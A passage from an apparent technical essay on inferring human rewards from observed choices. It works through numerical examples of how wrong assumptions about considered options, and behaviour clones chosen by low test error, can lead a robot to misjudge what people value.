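The median loss was zero in every row, so most mistakes didn't change what the robot did. The high average in the last row comes from a few very large losses, the worst of which was 24.7. In these cases, the person chose the least bad of several terrible routes, but the robot's list left out the worse routes they had rejected. Besides the chosen route, it contained only better ones that the person hadn't considered. The chosen route was the longest on the list and crossed the most lava, so the robot inferred that the person liked long routes and lava.

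A realistic bias could also do damage. When the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, the robot lost 0.67 because it assumed the person had considered and rejected a safe route that ended elsewhere.

Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, since a longer list is more likely to include the bad options that the person rejected. The advice is reasonable but tentative, as it rests on 24 randomly generated tests per row. Assuming too many options can also cause errors, as it did with the peanuts. If the person choosing between the snack and the meal fails to notice half the time that the meal is available, they wait only 18.9 percent of the time. An observer who knows the person's discount factor exactly, but assumes that they always see both options, infers that the meal is worth −3.7.

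### What low test error leaves out

Researchers usually judge a learned human model by how well it predicts choices left out of its training data. This tests the model only on goals people actually had, so a model can score well while ignoring goals, like the program that looked only at past choices.

Suppose researchers record people who value the meal at 3, 4 or 5 and give the model these values. The people wait 35, 38 and 41 percent of the time. A clone that ignores the values and always predicts 38 percent has an average KL divergence from the truth of 0.0012 nats, compared with 0.0034 for a model with the right formula and a discount factor of 0.55. Someone choosing by test error would pick the clone. But the other model can still be used to estimate θ, though it may give 3 for someone whose true value is 4. The clone can't be used to estimate θ at all because its log-probabilities don't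 change with θ. Therefore c = 0, and Hong and colleagues' bound sets no limit on the reward error.

A clone could also respond to the goal too weakly, which is likely if its training data contain little variation in goals. Suppose it predicts perfectly at θ = 4, but its log-odds change only half as fast with θ as people's do. When a new person values the meal at 12 and waits 62 percent of the time, an observer using this clone infers θ = 20. Researchers can't measure the KL divergence in the bound for this person, because it is evaluated at the person's true reward, which the observer is trying to find.

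Hand-written models can be wrong in the same way, but their form forces the predictions to depend on the reward. This may help explain why Chan and colleagues got useful inferences from models that assumed the wrong strength of bias, while the model that predicted best in Shah and colleagues' grid experiment recovered almost no reward.

One remedy is to train on the error in the reward itself, as Schwarzer and colleagues do. They advise measuring that error in the states that a machine acting on the reward would visit.

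Researchers who want to keep a human model can instead vary the goals much more. If the people in the recordings value the meal at 0, 12 or 24, they wait 27, 62 or 88 percent of the time, respectively. The best clone that ignores these values has an average KL divergence of 0.14 nats, compared with 0.02 for the model with a discount factor of 0.55. With these recordings, researchers who chose the model with the lowest test error would pick the one they can use to infer a reward.
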